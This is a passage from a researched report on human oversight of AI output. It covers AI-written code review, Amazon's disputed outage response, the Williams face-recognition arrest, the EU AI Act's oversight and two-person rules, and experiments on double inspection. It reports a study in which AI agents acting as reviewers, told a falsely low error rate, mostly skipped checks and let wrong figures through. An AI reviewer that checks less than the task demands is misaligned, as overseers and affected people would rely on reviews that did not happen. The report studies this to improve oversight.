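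Some projects have turned these demands into rules. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement. Requiring human involvement again gives the reviewer someone to question, provided that person has understood the code and not just agreed to be named.

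### Twice as many changes at one company

Unlike the survey, which relied on reviewers' own accounts, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used records of what reviewers did at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer within twelve months. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

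Active developers made an average of 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of this increase was due to AI, and the researchers more cautiously estimate that using it multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored, and the typical change had grown from 35 lines to 61.

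The total number of changes rose 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The company handled the excess mostly with automated review by AI:

| Share of all changes | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
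| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

These percentages don't show how much the volume grew. For every 100 changes the company made in early 2025, it made about 310 by April 2026. If the earlier shares applied to early 2025, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, and the number that drew a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65. Reviewers as a group were therefore commenting on more code, but the amount of code had grown much faster.

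The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment does not prove that the reviewer skipped the reading, because a good change may need no comment, but it seems unlikely that all the extra changes were that good. Review became thinner for all code, not just for AI-authored changes. Compared with other changes by the same developer in the same month, AI-authored changes were about as likely to get a human review and received slightly more comments.

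He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The merge rate fell only slightly, and the share of changes that undid an earlier one (reverts) declined a little. After merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to follow it within two weeks with a bug fix than with a new feature.

These figures are weak evidence of how well people reviewed the code. A lenient reviewer merges more, so a steady merge rate could mean that the code was as good as before or that the standard had dropped. A revert happens only after someone notices a problem, and the share of reverts shrinks when the number of other changes grows. Reverts per developer rose, though more slowly than changes overall. The researchers point out that these measures miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. Flat rates would be expected if human review had been catching few serious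 errors all along, or if the additional errors had not yet come to light.

The missing reviews matter for accountability even if the code is fine. Late in the study, the company began approving some changes automatically. If one of them causes an outage, the change history will list an author, who may have read little of the code, and no human reviewer. Whoever decided which changes could skip human review can best explain why nobody else looked, much as a screening programme has to explain why only one reader checked a mammogram.

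The reviewers who remained had little reason to slow down, because the company's target counted merged changes regardless of how carefully they were reviewed. This may also explain why they behaved so differently from the people in the survey, many of whom the researchers recruited through open-source projects. A volunteer maintainer can refuse to read a stranger's sprawling submission, but an employee who refuses to read a colleague's delays a merge that counts toward a target the chief technology officer is watching.

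### Did Amazon require senior sign-off?

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours, leaving customers unable to check out or see prices. It was one of four serious incidents in a week. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's technology, devoted a weekly operations meeting to them. According to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, his briefing note said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted changes. Other outlets then reported this as a new rule.

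Amazon denies reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools, and told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior colleague's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving the tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have.

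Internal documents complicate Amazon's account. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting. The earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months, but that reference was deleted before the meeting. Treadwell also wrote that the company had not fully established safeguards for generative AI and would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop.

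That friction seems to have been a 90-day "code safety reset". NDTV, relaying Business Insider, says it covered 335 critical systems and required engineers to get two reviews and document a change before deploying it. As described, this rule depends on which system a change affects, not on whether AI helped write it, so it could exist without contradicting Amazon's denial. The evidence supports the claim that a senior executive's note mentioned senior sign-off for AI-assisted work, but it does not establish that engineers were ever required to get it.

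A few weeks earlier, Amazon had disputed another report, which said its AI coding tool Kiro had caused outages at its cloud business, AWS. Amazon confirmed one limited interruption and blamed "user error — specifically misconfigured access controls — not AI", as quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*. That may well be accurate, but access controls determine what a tool can change, so the explanation leaves open why Kiro could do so much damage and who should have limited it. Kiro is Amazon's own product, so the company has a reason to prefer an explanation that blames the user. The user may then end up in Elish's moral crumple zone, although Amazon's March statement puts part of the blame on its own systems.

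### Skill, delay and blame

Whatever happened at Amazon, other companies may be tempted to require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior ones. The best argument for this rule is that senior engineers know things their junior colleagues don't. In the incident Amazon describes, an experienced engineer might have known that the wiki was out of date. But a rule about AI-assisted code might not have required that engineer's approval, because the AI had supplied advice rather than code.

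The rule would also take a lot of senior engineers' time. Suppose a team has two senior engineers and eight junior ones, and each junior submits 44 changes a month, 90% of them AI-assisted. Those figures match the company He and colleagues studied. The seniors would have to approve about 317 changes a month, or 158 each. At half an hour per change, that is 79 hours each, about half their working time. Senior engineers at that company were also producing more code. Under the rule, seniors would have to write less code, make their colleagues wait, or approve changes after a glance.

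Some delay may be useful, because it could encourage junior engineers to submit fewer and smaller changes and to check them first. But it could also encourage them to hide their use of AI, which would defeat the rule. Requiring extra review for changes to critical systems avoids this problem, because nobody can hide which system a change affects.

The rule shifts blame more easily than anything else, because putting a senior engineer's name on a change takes no time. If she has the hours to read the change and can refuse it, it's fair to ask her about an error she missed. If she has 158 changes to approve and no relief from her other work, she is in the same position as the reviewer with 400 items in a shift, and naming her mostly protects the junior engineer and the manager who set the workload. Naming one person may still help if a review would otherwise wait for whoever gets to it first.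 Meta has tested this in an experiment.

### When checking pays for the approver

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a way to work out how much checking an approver has reason to do. Its example is a business brief rather than code. The brief contains nine figures from company filings, each of which takes 3 minutes to look up, so a full check takes 27 minutes. An error that gets through takes 600 minutes to deal with later. If a full check always finds an error, and *q* is the chance that the draft contains one, skipping the check leads to an average of 600 × *q* minutes of later work. Checking therefore saves time on average when *q* is above 27/600, or 4.5%.

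This counts all the time lost to an error, no matter who loses it. In many companies, customers and the engineers who get called out at night lose most of it. Suppose the approver loses only a tenth, or 60 minutes. Checking then saves her time only when *q* is above 27/60, or 45%. If one draft in ten contains an error, a full check saves everyone together an average of 33 minutes (60 − 27), but the approver loses an average of 21 minutes (27 − 6), so she would skip it if she cared only about her own time.

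Real reviewers can also check partially, which Lijo's second model allows. If the code contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*k*), where *k* is the average number of minutes it takes to find one. Each further minute is less likely to reveal an error. The reviewer does best to stop when the chance that an error remains has fallen to *k*/(*c* − *R*), where *c* is the loss from an error that gets through and *R* is the time needed to repair one she finds, both in minutes. With Lijo's illustrative values of *k* = 5, *c* = 600 and *R* = 10, that is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

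If one draft in five is wrong, reaching that level takes about 16 minutes. For an approver who bears a tenth of the cost of an escaped error but the full cost of repairs, *c* is 60 and the stopping point is 5/50, or 10%. She stops checking after three and a half minutes and lets through about twelve times as many errors, but the approval looks the same in the history. A better AI would not reduce the number of errors that get through until its error rate fell below 10%, because she would check less.

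The numbers for code would be different. Some bugs do no harm, and others close a shop for six hours. Most engineers also care about their work and their colleagues, so they feel a larger share of the harm from an error. Fear of blame can make that share too large. If an error that the approver misses is three times as bad for her as for everyone together, for instance because she could lose her job, she benefits from checking whenever the error rate is above 1.5%, and she spends time on checks that aren't worth it overall.

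An approver also needs to know the AI's error rate, and a few good experiences are not enough to establish it. Lijo calculates that an approver would have to check about 67 drafts in a row fully, without finding an error, to be 95% confident that the rate is below 4.5%. A company could use this kind of audit to decide which changes can skip human review.

Lijo tested what happens when reviewers are told the wrong error rate. He used AI agents as the reviewers and stresses that the results are not direct evidence about people. The agents' instructions put each lookup at 3 minutes and each escaped error at 600. When 30% of the drafts contained an error and the instructions gave the true rate, the agents caught every error. When the instructions gave 3% instead, the agents looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. Telling the agents to treat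 the 3% as unverified did not clearly help.

The result is more relevant to the automated reviews that He and colleagues observed than to the human ones. An AI reviewer faces no consequences for an error, so how carefully it checks may depend on its instructions. Whoever writes them should be able to explain the figures they chose.

A company could try to close the gap by making human reviewers bear more of the consequences, which is roughly what a sign-off rule does. Raising the approver's share from a tenth to a half would lower her threshold from 45% to 9%, but only if she has 27 minutes for the check. Making the check shorter helps without adding blame. If smaller changes and clearer explanations cut it to 9 minutes, the threshold for an approver who bears a tenth of the consequences falls to 15%. The reviewers whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed were asking for much the same thing when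 they put off very large changes and vague descriptions. Preparing smaller, clearer changes gives some of the work back to the person who asked the AI for the code, who should be able to say what it is for.

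## The EU AI Act's oversight duties and its two-person rule for face recognition

The European Union's AI Act will require two people to verify a face recognition match separately before anyone acts on it. They may have less to check than a second engineer approving a code change, who can read the code. When Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft he had nothing to do with, a witness had picked him out of a lineup and a magistrate had signed a warrant, but everything against him came from one blurry video and the face recognition software that had searched it. How much the Act's rule would help someone in Williams's position depends on what "separately" means and on an exception that can cover the police.

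### From a blurry still to a warrant

In October 2018, a shoplifter stole several watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The surveillance video was poorly lit, and the thief wore a hat and never looked directly at the camera. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) later sued the city, its police chief and the detective in charge on Williams's behalf. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) describes the investigation in detail, but the case was settled, so much of that account remains allegation.

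Police sent a still from the video to the Michigan State Police, whose software returned an expired driving licence photo of Williams as a possible match, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The detective then put Williams's current licence photo in an array with photos of five other people and showed it to a security consultant for the shop, who picked Williams. She had not been at the shop on the day of the theft and knew the thief only from the video. The complaint alleges that police had told her about the face recognition lead, that she compared the photos with a still while choosing, and that the detective was in the room.

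| Step | Who took it | What they relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Michigan State Police, using software | A still from the video and a photo database |
| Lineup | The shop's security consultant | The video, a still from it and the knowledge that software had produced a lead |
| Warrant request | The detective | The match and the consultant's choice |
| Warrant | A magistrate | The detective's request |

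The complaint alleges that the detective's request left out most of the reasons for doubt, so the magistrate could not weigh them. It did not mention that the consultant had never seen the thief in person, or that the software had matched Williams's expired photo rather than his current one. Police had also linked the thief to a number plate from other shop thefts, and the plate had no connection to Williams. The detective could have checked where Williams was at the time. The complaint says he was driving home from work outside Detroit.

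The ACLU calls this kind of lineup "rigged" in its *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024). The software searches for people who resemble the thief, so a witness who compares faces with the same image will tend to pick the person the software matched.

An example with invented rates for the consultant and phone records shows how little such a lineup adds. Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, estimated that the software used by itself would misidentify people 96% of the time, so a match has a 4% chance of being right. Suppose the consultant would pick the real thief 90% of the time and an innocent lookalike 70% of the time. Her choice then raises the chance that the suspect is guilty from 4% to only about 5%. Phone records that placed him near the shop would be far stronger evidence. If phone records would place 90% of guilty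 suspects and 5% of innocent ones there, they would raise the chance from 4% to about 43%.

Craig blamed the arrest on "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The detective did have more control than most people who check an AI's output, because he could have looked for other evidence and he wrote the warrant request himself. But Craig's explanation leaves out the people who could have written a face recognition policy and trained the detective. The complaint alleges that the police department had no such policy when it began using the technology and never trained him to be a detective.

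### Detroit's new rules

Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 (ABC News, *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*) but did not admit liability. The settlement also commits the police to new rules that the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan can enforce until June 2028 (settlement attached to the court's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice*, 2024).

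Detroit police may now run a face recognition search only for a serious violent crime or a first-degree home invasion, which rules out shoplifting. An examiner must reject a photo of unsuitable quality. If the search produces a lead, a second examiner and a supervisor must also approve it. The report that goes to the detective must describe any flaws in the image and state how many other photos of the same person were in the database. In Williams's case, this could have revealed that the software had passed over his current licence photo. The report must also accompany any request for a warrant against the person it names, so the magistrate will see these details.

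Under the strictest rule, police may not arrest someone on a match alone, or on a match plus a lineup identification. They need other reliable evidence, and they must have some of it before they can hold a lineup. The detective must document how they found this evidence, and two supervisors must approve the warrant request. Under the new lineup rules, only an eyewitness may take part, the witness sees one photo at a time and states how confident they are, and nobody may tell them about the software's lead.

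The evidence rule probably protects people more than the extra signatures do. Both examiners and the supervisor look at the same images, and the second examiner knows that a colleague already believes they match. If the thief and the suspect look alike, all three may make the same mistake. A detective who has to find phone records or a witness would then likely discover that the suspect was somewhere else.

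The two-person rule should also be more effective than a warning. Detroit's policy had been since September 2019 that a match was "not to be considered a positive identification", according to a letter from the ACLU of Maryland. Officers still arrested Williams four months later, and the city faced another lawsuit over a face recognition arrest, *Woodruff v. City of Detroit*, in 2023.

### What providers and deployers must do

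The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For a face recognition search, the provider would be the software company and the deployer might be a police force.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the provider's duties. A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can do this by building safeguards into the system, by specifying measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

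- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override what it produces
- stop it safely.

Article 26 then requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. But according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer remains free to organise its own resources, and neither article sets a minimum time per case. The hypothetical reviewer with 400 items in a shift could have thorough training, full authority to reject any item and a stop button, and still have time to check only 48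 of them. It seems sensible to read "necessary support" as including enough time, but a regulator or court would have to adopt that reading.

In practice, teams point to an organisational chart and assume that it satisfies Article 26, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. A chart can show who has the title of overseer, but not whether that person has ever rejected an output or what happened to them when they did. In an opinion piece, *AI's human in the loop means you* (2026), Victoria McClune similarly argues that the Act requires someone who can override the system, but that workplaces penalise the person who does.

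None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote face recognition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. For high-risk AI in regulated products, they start in August 2028.

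The amendments also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among people who work with AI. They now have to support its development but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems, so the change matters most for staff who use AI outside that category.

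### The two-person rule and its exceptions

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Read literally, the rule applies to putting someone's photo in a lineup because of a match as well as to arresting them.

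The rule applies to law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum unless EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Article 14 gives no test for what is disproportionate. A country could reasonably waive the rule for an urgent search for a kidnapped child. A waiver would be harder to justify in a case like Williams's, where police made the arrest 15 months after the theft and had ample time to have a second person check the match.

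A broad waiver would exempt the organisations that can do the most damage with a false match, since they can jail or deport people. The two-person rule would still apply to other users, such as a shop that uses face recognition to spot known thieves, if other laws allow that use.

Article 26(10) provides a safeguard when police use a face recognition system to search recorded images after the event. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely on the output" of the system. They also need approval from a judge or an independent authority within 48 hours, unless they are using the system to first identify a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. That exemption would probably cover a search like the one that led to Williams.

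The word "solely" in Article 26(10) may leave a gap. Detroit police had a match and a lineup identification, so they could have argued that the arrest was not based solely on the software's output. The settlement rules out that argument. European judges could also rule it out by reading "solely" strictly, much as the EU's Court of Justice looked past the lender's formal role in the credit-score case *OQ v Land Hessen*. But that judgment concerned a different law, and nobody has yet tested Article 26(10) in this way.

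### What "separately" has to mean

A recital in the Act's explanatory introduction allows a fairly undemanding version of the two-person rule. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two people may come from the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. It also states that the rule should not create an unnecessary burden. An operator could confirm a match and turn the screen towards a colleague, who then confirms it too. The file would show two names, but it is doubtful that the two people would have verified the match separately.

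To see what is at stake, suppose the software produces 1,000 false matches and each reviewer on her own would wrongly confirm 100 of them. The second reviewer's contribution depends on how she works:

| How the second reviewer judges | False matches that both confirm |
|---|---|
| Alone, with errors unrelated to the first reviewer's | 10 |
| Copies the first reviewer's answer half the time, otherwise as above | 55 |
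| Alone, but the same resemblances fool both reviewers | 100 |

For the rule to add much, the second reviewer must at least not know what the first one decided. Even then, two similar faces can fool both reviewers, so it would be better for one to compare the photos while the other looks for evidence that the person was elsewhere. In Williams's case, a call to his employer could have cleared him even if a second reviewer had also misjudged his photo.

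The rule also makes deployers reject more correct matches. Both reviewers have to confirm a match, so if each wrongly rejects 5% of correct matches and their errors are unrelated, the deployer loses almost 10% of them. For a police force, some of the lost matches identify guilty suspects. This is one of the better arguments for a limited exception, though police can still investigate those suspects in other ways.

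Article 14(5) does not specify what happens when the two reviewers disagree. The natural reading is that the deployer may not act, but the phrase "at least two" doesn't clearly prevent it from asking a third person. If the deployer asked a third person after every disagreement, and all three made unrelated errors, 28 rather than 10 of the 1,000 false matches would get two confirmations. A deployer that kept asking until two people confirmed the match would let through even more. The article also does not specify whether the second reviewer can work for the first, who might dislike being contradicted by a subordinate.

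A provider could settle some of these questions in the software. Article 14(5) requires the measures that the provider builds in or specifies to "ensure" that the rule is followed. The software could hide the first reviewer's answer from the second, prompt the second to record an answer and a reason, and release the identification only if both confirm it. It could also log how many people were asked, so that a deployer could not discard a refusal unnoticed.

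### Who has to deal with automation bias

Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the provider is the wrong party to hold this duty, or at least should not hold it alone. Research on automation bias points to many causes, including tiredness, workload, training, task complexity, the people around the overseer and whether the overseer is accountable for the outcome. The provider controls the system's interface and instructions, but the deployer controls most of the other factors, and its duties in Article 26 do not mention automation bias.

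Laux and Ruschemeier think a provider could not comply with Article 14 just by warning in the manual that people tend to trust machines too much, because the article requires oversight to be effective. They also think Article 26 can plausibly be read as obliging deployers to address the causes of excessive trust that they control, since an overseer can hardly have the "necessary" training and support otherwise. This seems right as a matter of policy, because an overseer who has read the warning but has 72 seconds per item will still rely on the machine. But a deployer facing a fine would probably contest their interpretation.

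If only the provider has the duty, it might also design its system to make people distrust it, because the Act mentions the danger of following an AI too readily but not of rejecting it too readily. Needless overrides would then harm the deployer and the people they affect. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have accepted human error to keep decisions with humans.

The duty will be hard to enforce even if everyone agrees who has it. Awareness is a state of mind, and one mistaken approval does not prove that the overseer was biased. Showing bias usually requires many decisions, ideally from an experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert psychologists, who could examine the working conditions and look for signs of inattention in the timing of overseers' decisions.

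Another difficulty is that people may disagree about what the overseer should have decided. In one example, the provider of a hiring program treats a selection rate for one group below 80% of another's as a sign of unfairness. If an employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interviews, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the threshold, but an overseer could reasonably judge the process fair. False face matches are easier to judge because the police can often establish later that they had the wrong person. A police force could therefore measure how often its reviewers confirm false matches, which a hiring department cannot do as easily for unfair decisions.

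Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias. Testing each oversight arrangement for this bias would be the most thorough approach, but they doubt that legislators would impose the expense on every high-risk system. A modest version seems affordable for face recognition. The deployer could slip known false matches into the reviewers' normal work and count how many they confirm. This would also show whether the second reviewer catches any that the first missed.

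### Green's case against relying on oversight

Even a well-enforced oversight duty could do harm if it makes people too comfortable with a bad system. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that many oversight rules do this. They let a government agency use a risky algorithm as long as a person oversees it, although the evidence suggests that people are poor at the task. If the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the front-line employee who made the final decision. Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they justify its use and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and that the public have a say in the decision.

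Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that Williams wanted the Detroit police to stop using face recognition altogether. The ACLU considers any police use of it "deeply problematic", but it negotiated rules that it now describes as the best in the country for forces that insist on using it. A police chief can quote that praise in defence of the technology. The rules may still have been the best result available, since both sides had to agree to a settlement and the alternative was to continue the lawsuit.

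Green's critics can cite the Allegheny County child-welfare hotline as evidence that people are not always so poor at oversight. Call screeners there were less likely to follow the risk score when a software fault had made it wrong. Gaube and colleagues cite Green and accept that oversight is sometimes beyond human ability, but they think it can work if an organisation designs it well and does not depend on one person. In their framework, front-line staff correct individual outputs, developers watch for problems that emerge over many cases, and compliance officers enforce the rules. This framework answers Green only where the organisation has checked that its arrangement works.

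Another defense of the AI Act is that oversight is not its only safeguard. Article 14 describes oversight as protection particularly against risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so on paper a provider can't compensate for a bad system by adding a reviewer. A further defense is that agencies might use the same tools with less supervision if the law did not require any. That defense is weaker where a ban is realistic, and many jurisdictions have banned the use of face recognition, according to the complaint in Williams's case.

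Green's argument seems strongest against Article 26, because a deployer can appoint a trained overseer without showing that she catches errors. It is weaker against Detroit's rule on independent evidence, which could stop a wrongful arrest even if every reviewer believed the match. Limiting searches to serious crimes also prevents some errors without anyone having to notice them. Both rules restrict what the police may do with the software, so they depend less on how closely people check its output.

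### A named senior manager

Executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, have suggested that keeping overall accountability at the top matters more than having a human in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

British banking rules show how this can work. Each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can penalise the manager personally, provided they show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Regulators do not have to find out which employee approved a particular output, and blaming that employee does not settle whether the manager took reasonable steps.

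In the invented case of the refused loan, the head of lending knew that the credit agency's records were out of date. Under the AI Act, an inquiry might begin with the credit officer and ask whether she had the competence and authority to override the score. If the bank's conduct broke a financial rule, a British regulator could start with the head of lending and ask what he had done about the records. He is the better person to ask, because he could have corrected the problem for every applicant, while she could at best have caught it one file at a time.

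Senior managers also decide the workload, the targets and whether anyone tests the reviewers. A manager who expects to answer for a missed error has a reason to find out whether 72 seconds per item is enough. But she may protect herself by asking her staff to sign more attestations, which would shift the blame back to them. To prevent this, regulators would have to judge "reasonable steps" by whether the checks worked, not by how many forms the staff had signed.

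The two approaches can coexist. Under the AI Act, a bank that complies with the EU's rules on its internal governance automatically meets Article 26's duty to monitor a high-risk system, but it must still appoint competent overseers. Outside finance, Article 26 places its duties on the deployer as an organisation and does not require it to name a senior person responsible for how oversight works.

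Police departments could borrow the idea. Detroit's directive treats any violation as major misconduct punishable by dismissal, which most directly threatens an examiner or detective who skips a step. A department could also require a named commander to report how many matches turned out to be false, how many of those the reviewers had confirmed, and what the department changed as a result.

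## Experiments on several people and a machine checking the same work

Rules such as the AI Act's two-person requirement rely on a second checker finding much of what the first missed. Suppose two people each catch 80% of errors and their misses are unrelated. Out of 100 errors, the first misses 20 and the second catches 16 of those, so together they catch 96%. If the second catches only 30% of what the first missed, that adds six errors, and together they catch 86%.

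The lower figure doesn't have to mean that anyone was careless. Suppose that 50 of 70 errors are so obvious that everyone catches them, and that each person has a 30% chance of catching any of the other 20. One person working alone finds an average of 56 errors, or 80%. Two people find about 60, or 86%, even if both work as hard as they would alone, because the first checker leaves only hard errors for the second.

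Even very good judges make many of the same mistakes. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) examined groups of three forecasters from the most accurate tenth of a large panel. All three failed on 2.95% of questions, about 20 times the 0.15% expected if their errors were unrelated.

### Loafing, diffusion and justified trust

The second checker may also try less hard. Psychologists call it social loafing when a person puts less effort into a task in a team than they would alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarises classic experiments in which people clapped more quietly or pulled less hard on a rope when others were doing it too. Loafing is more likely when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner performs well, and when people's contributions duplicate each other, all of which can happen in double checking.

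Diffusion of responsibility, as in *Lacey v. State Farm*, is a broader term that also covers the bystander effect, in which people do nothing because they expect someone else to act. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses the term more formally, for any outcome that leaves two parties responsible at once. In its example, two factories pollute a river, and the fish die only because both did. A missed error is similar because either checker could have caught it, so both can be responsible in this sense even if each feels that it was mainly the other's job.

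A second checker can also sensibly do less when the first is good. In Lijo's example of a business brief, a full check saves time overall only if the chance of an error is above 4.5%. If one brief in ten contains an error, a lone checker should check them all. But if a colleague has already corrected 80% of the errors, only 2% of the briefs still contain one, and a second full check takes more time than it saves. Doing less is loafing if the remaining errors are worth finding and the second checker relaxes because someone else shares the work.

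These motives are hard to separate because a reliable partner encourages both. To separate them, an experiment could keep the partner's accuracy the same and change only whether anyone can see what the second checker contributed. The inspection experiments described here did not do this, so they are better evidence of how people behave when checking after a good partner than of why they behave that way.

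### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people loaf when their partner is a robot. They analysed the results of 42 students, who each searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. About half worked alone. The others received boards on which a robot arm had supposedly marked the defects, and had to find any it had missed and remove any wrong marks. In fact, the researchers had chosen the marks beforehand. The marks were complete and correct for the first 240 images, but in the last 80, five of the 24 defects had no mark.

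The researchers blurred the images except for a small square that participants moved with the mouse. This let them measure how much of each board people uncovered and how long they took. Neither measure differed significantly between the groups. Both groups uncovered about 90% of the image area on average and sped up from about 19 seconds per image to 11. The statistical tests of effort covered only the first three blocks of 80 images, before the robot missed anything. In a questionnaire afterwards, both groups said they had worked hard, done a good job and felt responsible, again with no significant differences.

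However, participants who followed the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five unmarked defects (66%), while those working alone found 4.2 (85%). The reported p-value of .029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which tests only for a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give roughly .06, just above the usual threshold of .05, so the result needs confirmation from a larger experiment.

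Cymek and colleagues suggest that people kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what they uncovered. This may have been loafing, but it may also have been reasonable trust in a robot that had missed nothing for 240 images. Practice could matter too, because people tend to miss things they rarely find. Those working alone had been finding unmarked defects all along, whereas the others had not yet come across one. The experiment had no human partner for comparison, so it cannot show whether people relax more when checking after a machine than after a colleague.

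The robot would still have helped a factory a great deal. People working alone found about 80% of the defects, so they would miss 19 out of 96. An inspector who kept all of the robot's correct marks and found 3.3 of the five defects it missed would leave fewer than two. But if a missed defect caused an accident, a record of viewing time would be poor evidence of how carefully she had looked, because by the measures in this experiment she would have seemed as diligent as someone working alone.

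### Double inspection with the first result hidden or visible

Cymek's 2024 paper reports two experiments with pairs of people and no machine. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E among similar-looking Fs and visual noise. A tenth of the images contained an E. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two. A coloured frame put them under slight time pressure.

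In the first experiment, which had 60 participants in the final analysis, the second inspector could not see the first one's marks. In the second experiment, with 57, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from a partner. Cymek had scripted them to be correct for the first three blocks of 80 images and absent in the fourth, as if a reliable colleague had become tired. The table compares people working alone with first and second inspectors:

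| Measure | First result hidden | First result visible |
|---|---|---|
| Image area inspected | No significant difference | No significant overall difference |
| Time per image | No significant difference | Second inspectors (7.0 seconds) faster than first (8.9), but neither significantly different from people working alone (7.6) |
| Targets found | No significant difference | No significant difference in the fourth block |
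| False alarms per person | No significant difference | Fewer for second inspectors (0.4) than for first (3.8) or people working alone (1.6) |
| Self-rated effort | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Therefore, neither experiment found social loafing by its usual definition, since people in teams did not put in significantly less effort than people working alone. Second inspectors who saw marks worked faster than first inspectors, but part of that difference may be because first inspectors took extra care when a colleague would see their results. With about 20 people per group, the experiments could have missed a moderate effect.

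With the first result hidden, pairs found 71% of the targets, while people working alone found 40%. If two people had each detected targets at the solo rate and their misses had been unrelated, together they would have found about 64%. Pairs did better than this because each member found slightly more than the solo participants did, though this difference was not significant. In the fourth block of the second experiment, pairs found 67% and solo participants found 36%. Pairs also raised more false alarms in both experiments.

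Earlier studies that Cymek reviews had less reassuring results. In one, participants checked the quality of chemical products while also doing two other tasks. Second inspectors cut their effort substantially when they could see a reliable partner's ratings, but not when the ratings were hidden. In another simulated chemical plant, two people monitoring an automated system at the same time each checked it much less than one person alone did, so together they did not check a significantly greater share of its decisions. Two aviation studies also found that pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals. A second person in a self-driving test car would have a similar job, so Uber could not have counted on twice the vigilance.

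Cymek suspects that a heavy workload makes loafing more likely, which would matter for reviewers who have other duties. Her experiments changed other features of the task along with the workload, so they don't isolate its effect. A direct test would compare people doing the same inspection with and without a second task.

### One named reviewer at Meta

Diffusion of responsibility can also delay a check. At Meta, programmers could ask a whole team to review a code change instead of choosing a person, and each member might leave it to the others. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, tested a remedy in a randomised trial with 12,500 programmers. For half of them, whenever they requested only a team, the software also assigned one reviewer at random from the three people it ranked as most suitable.

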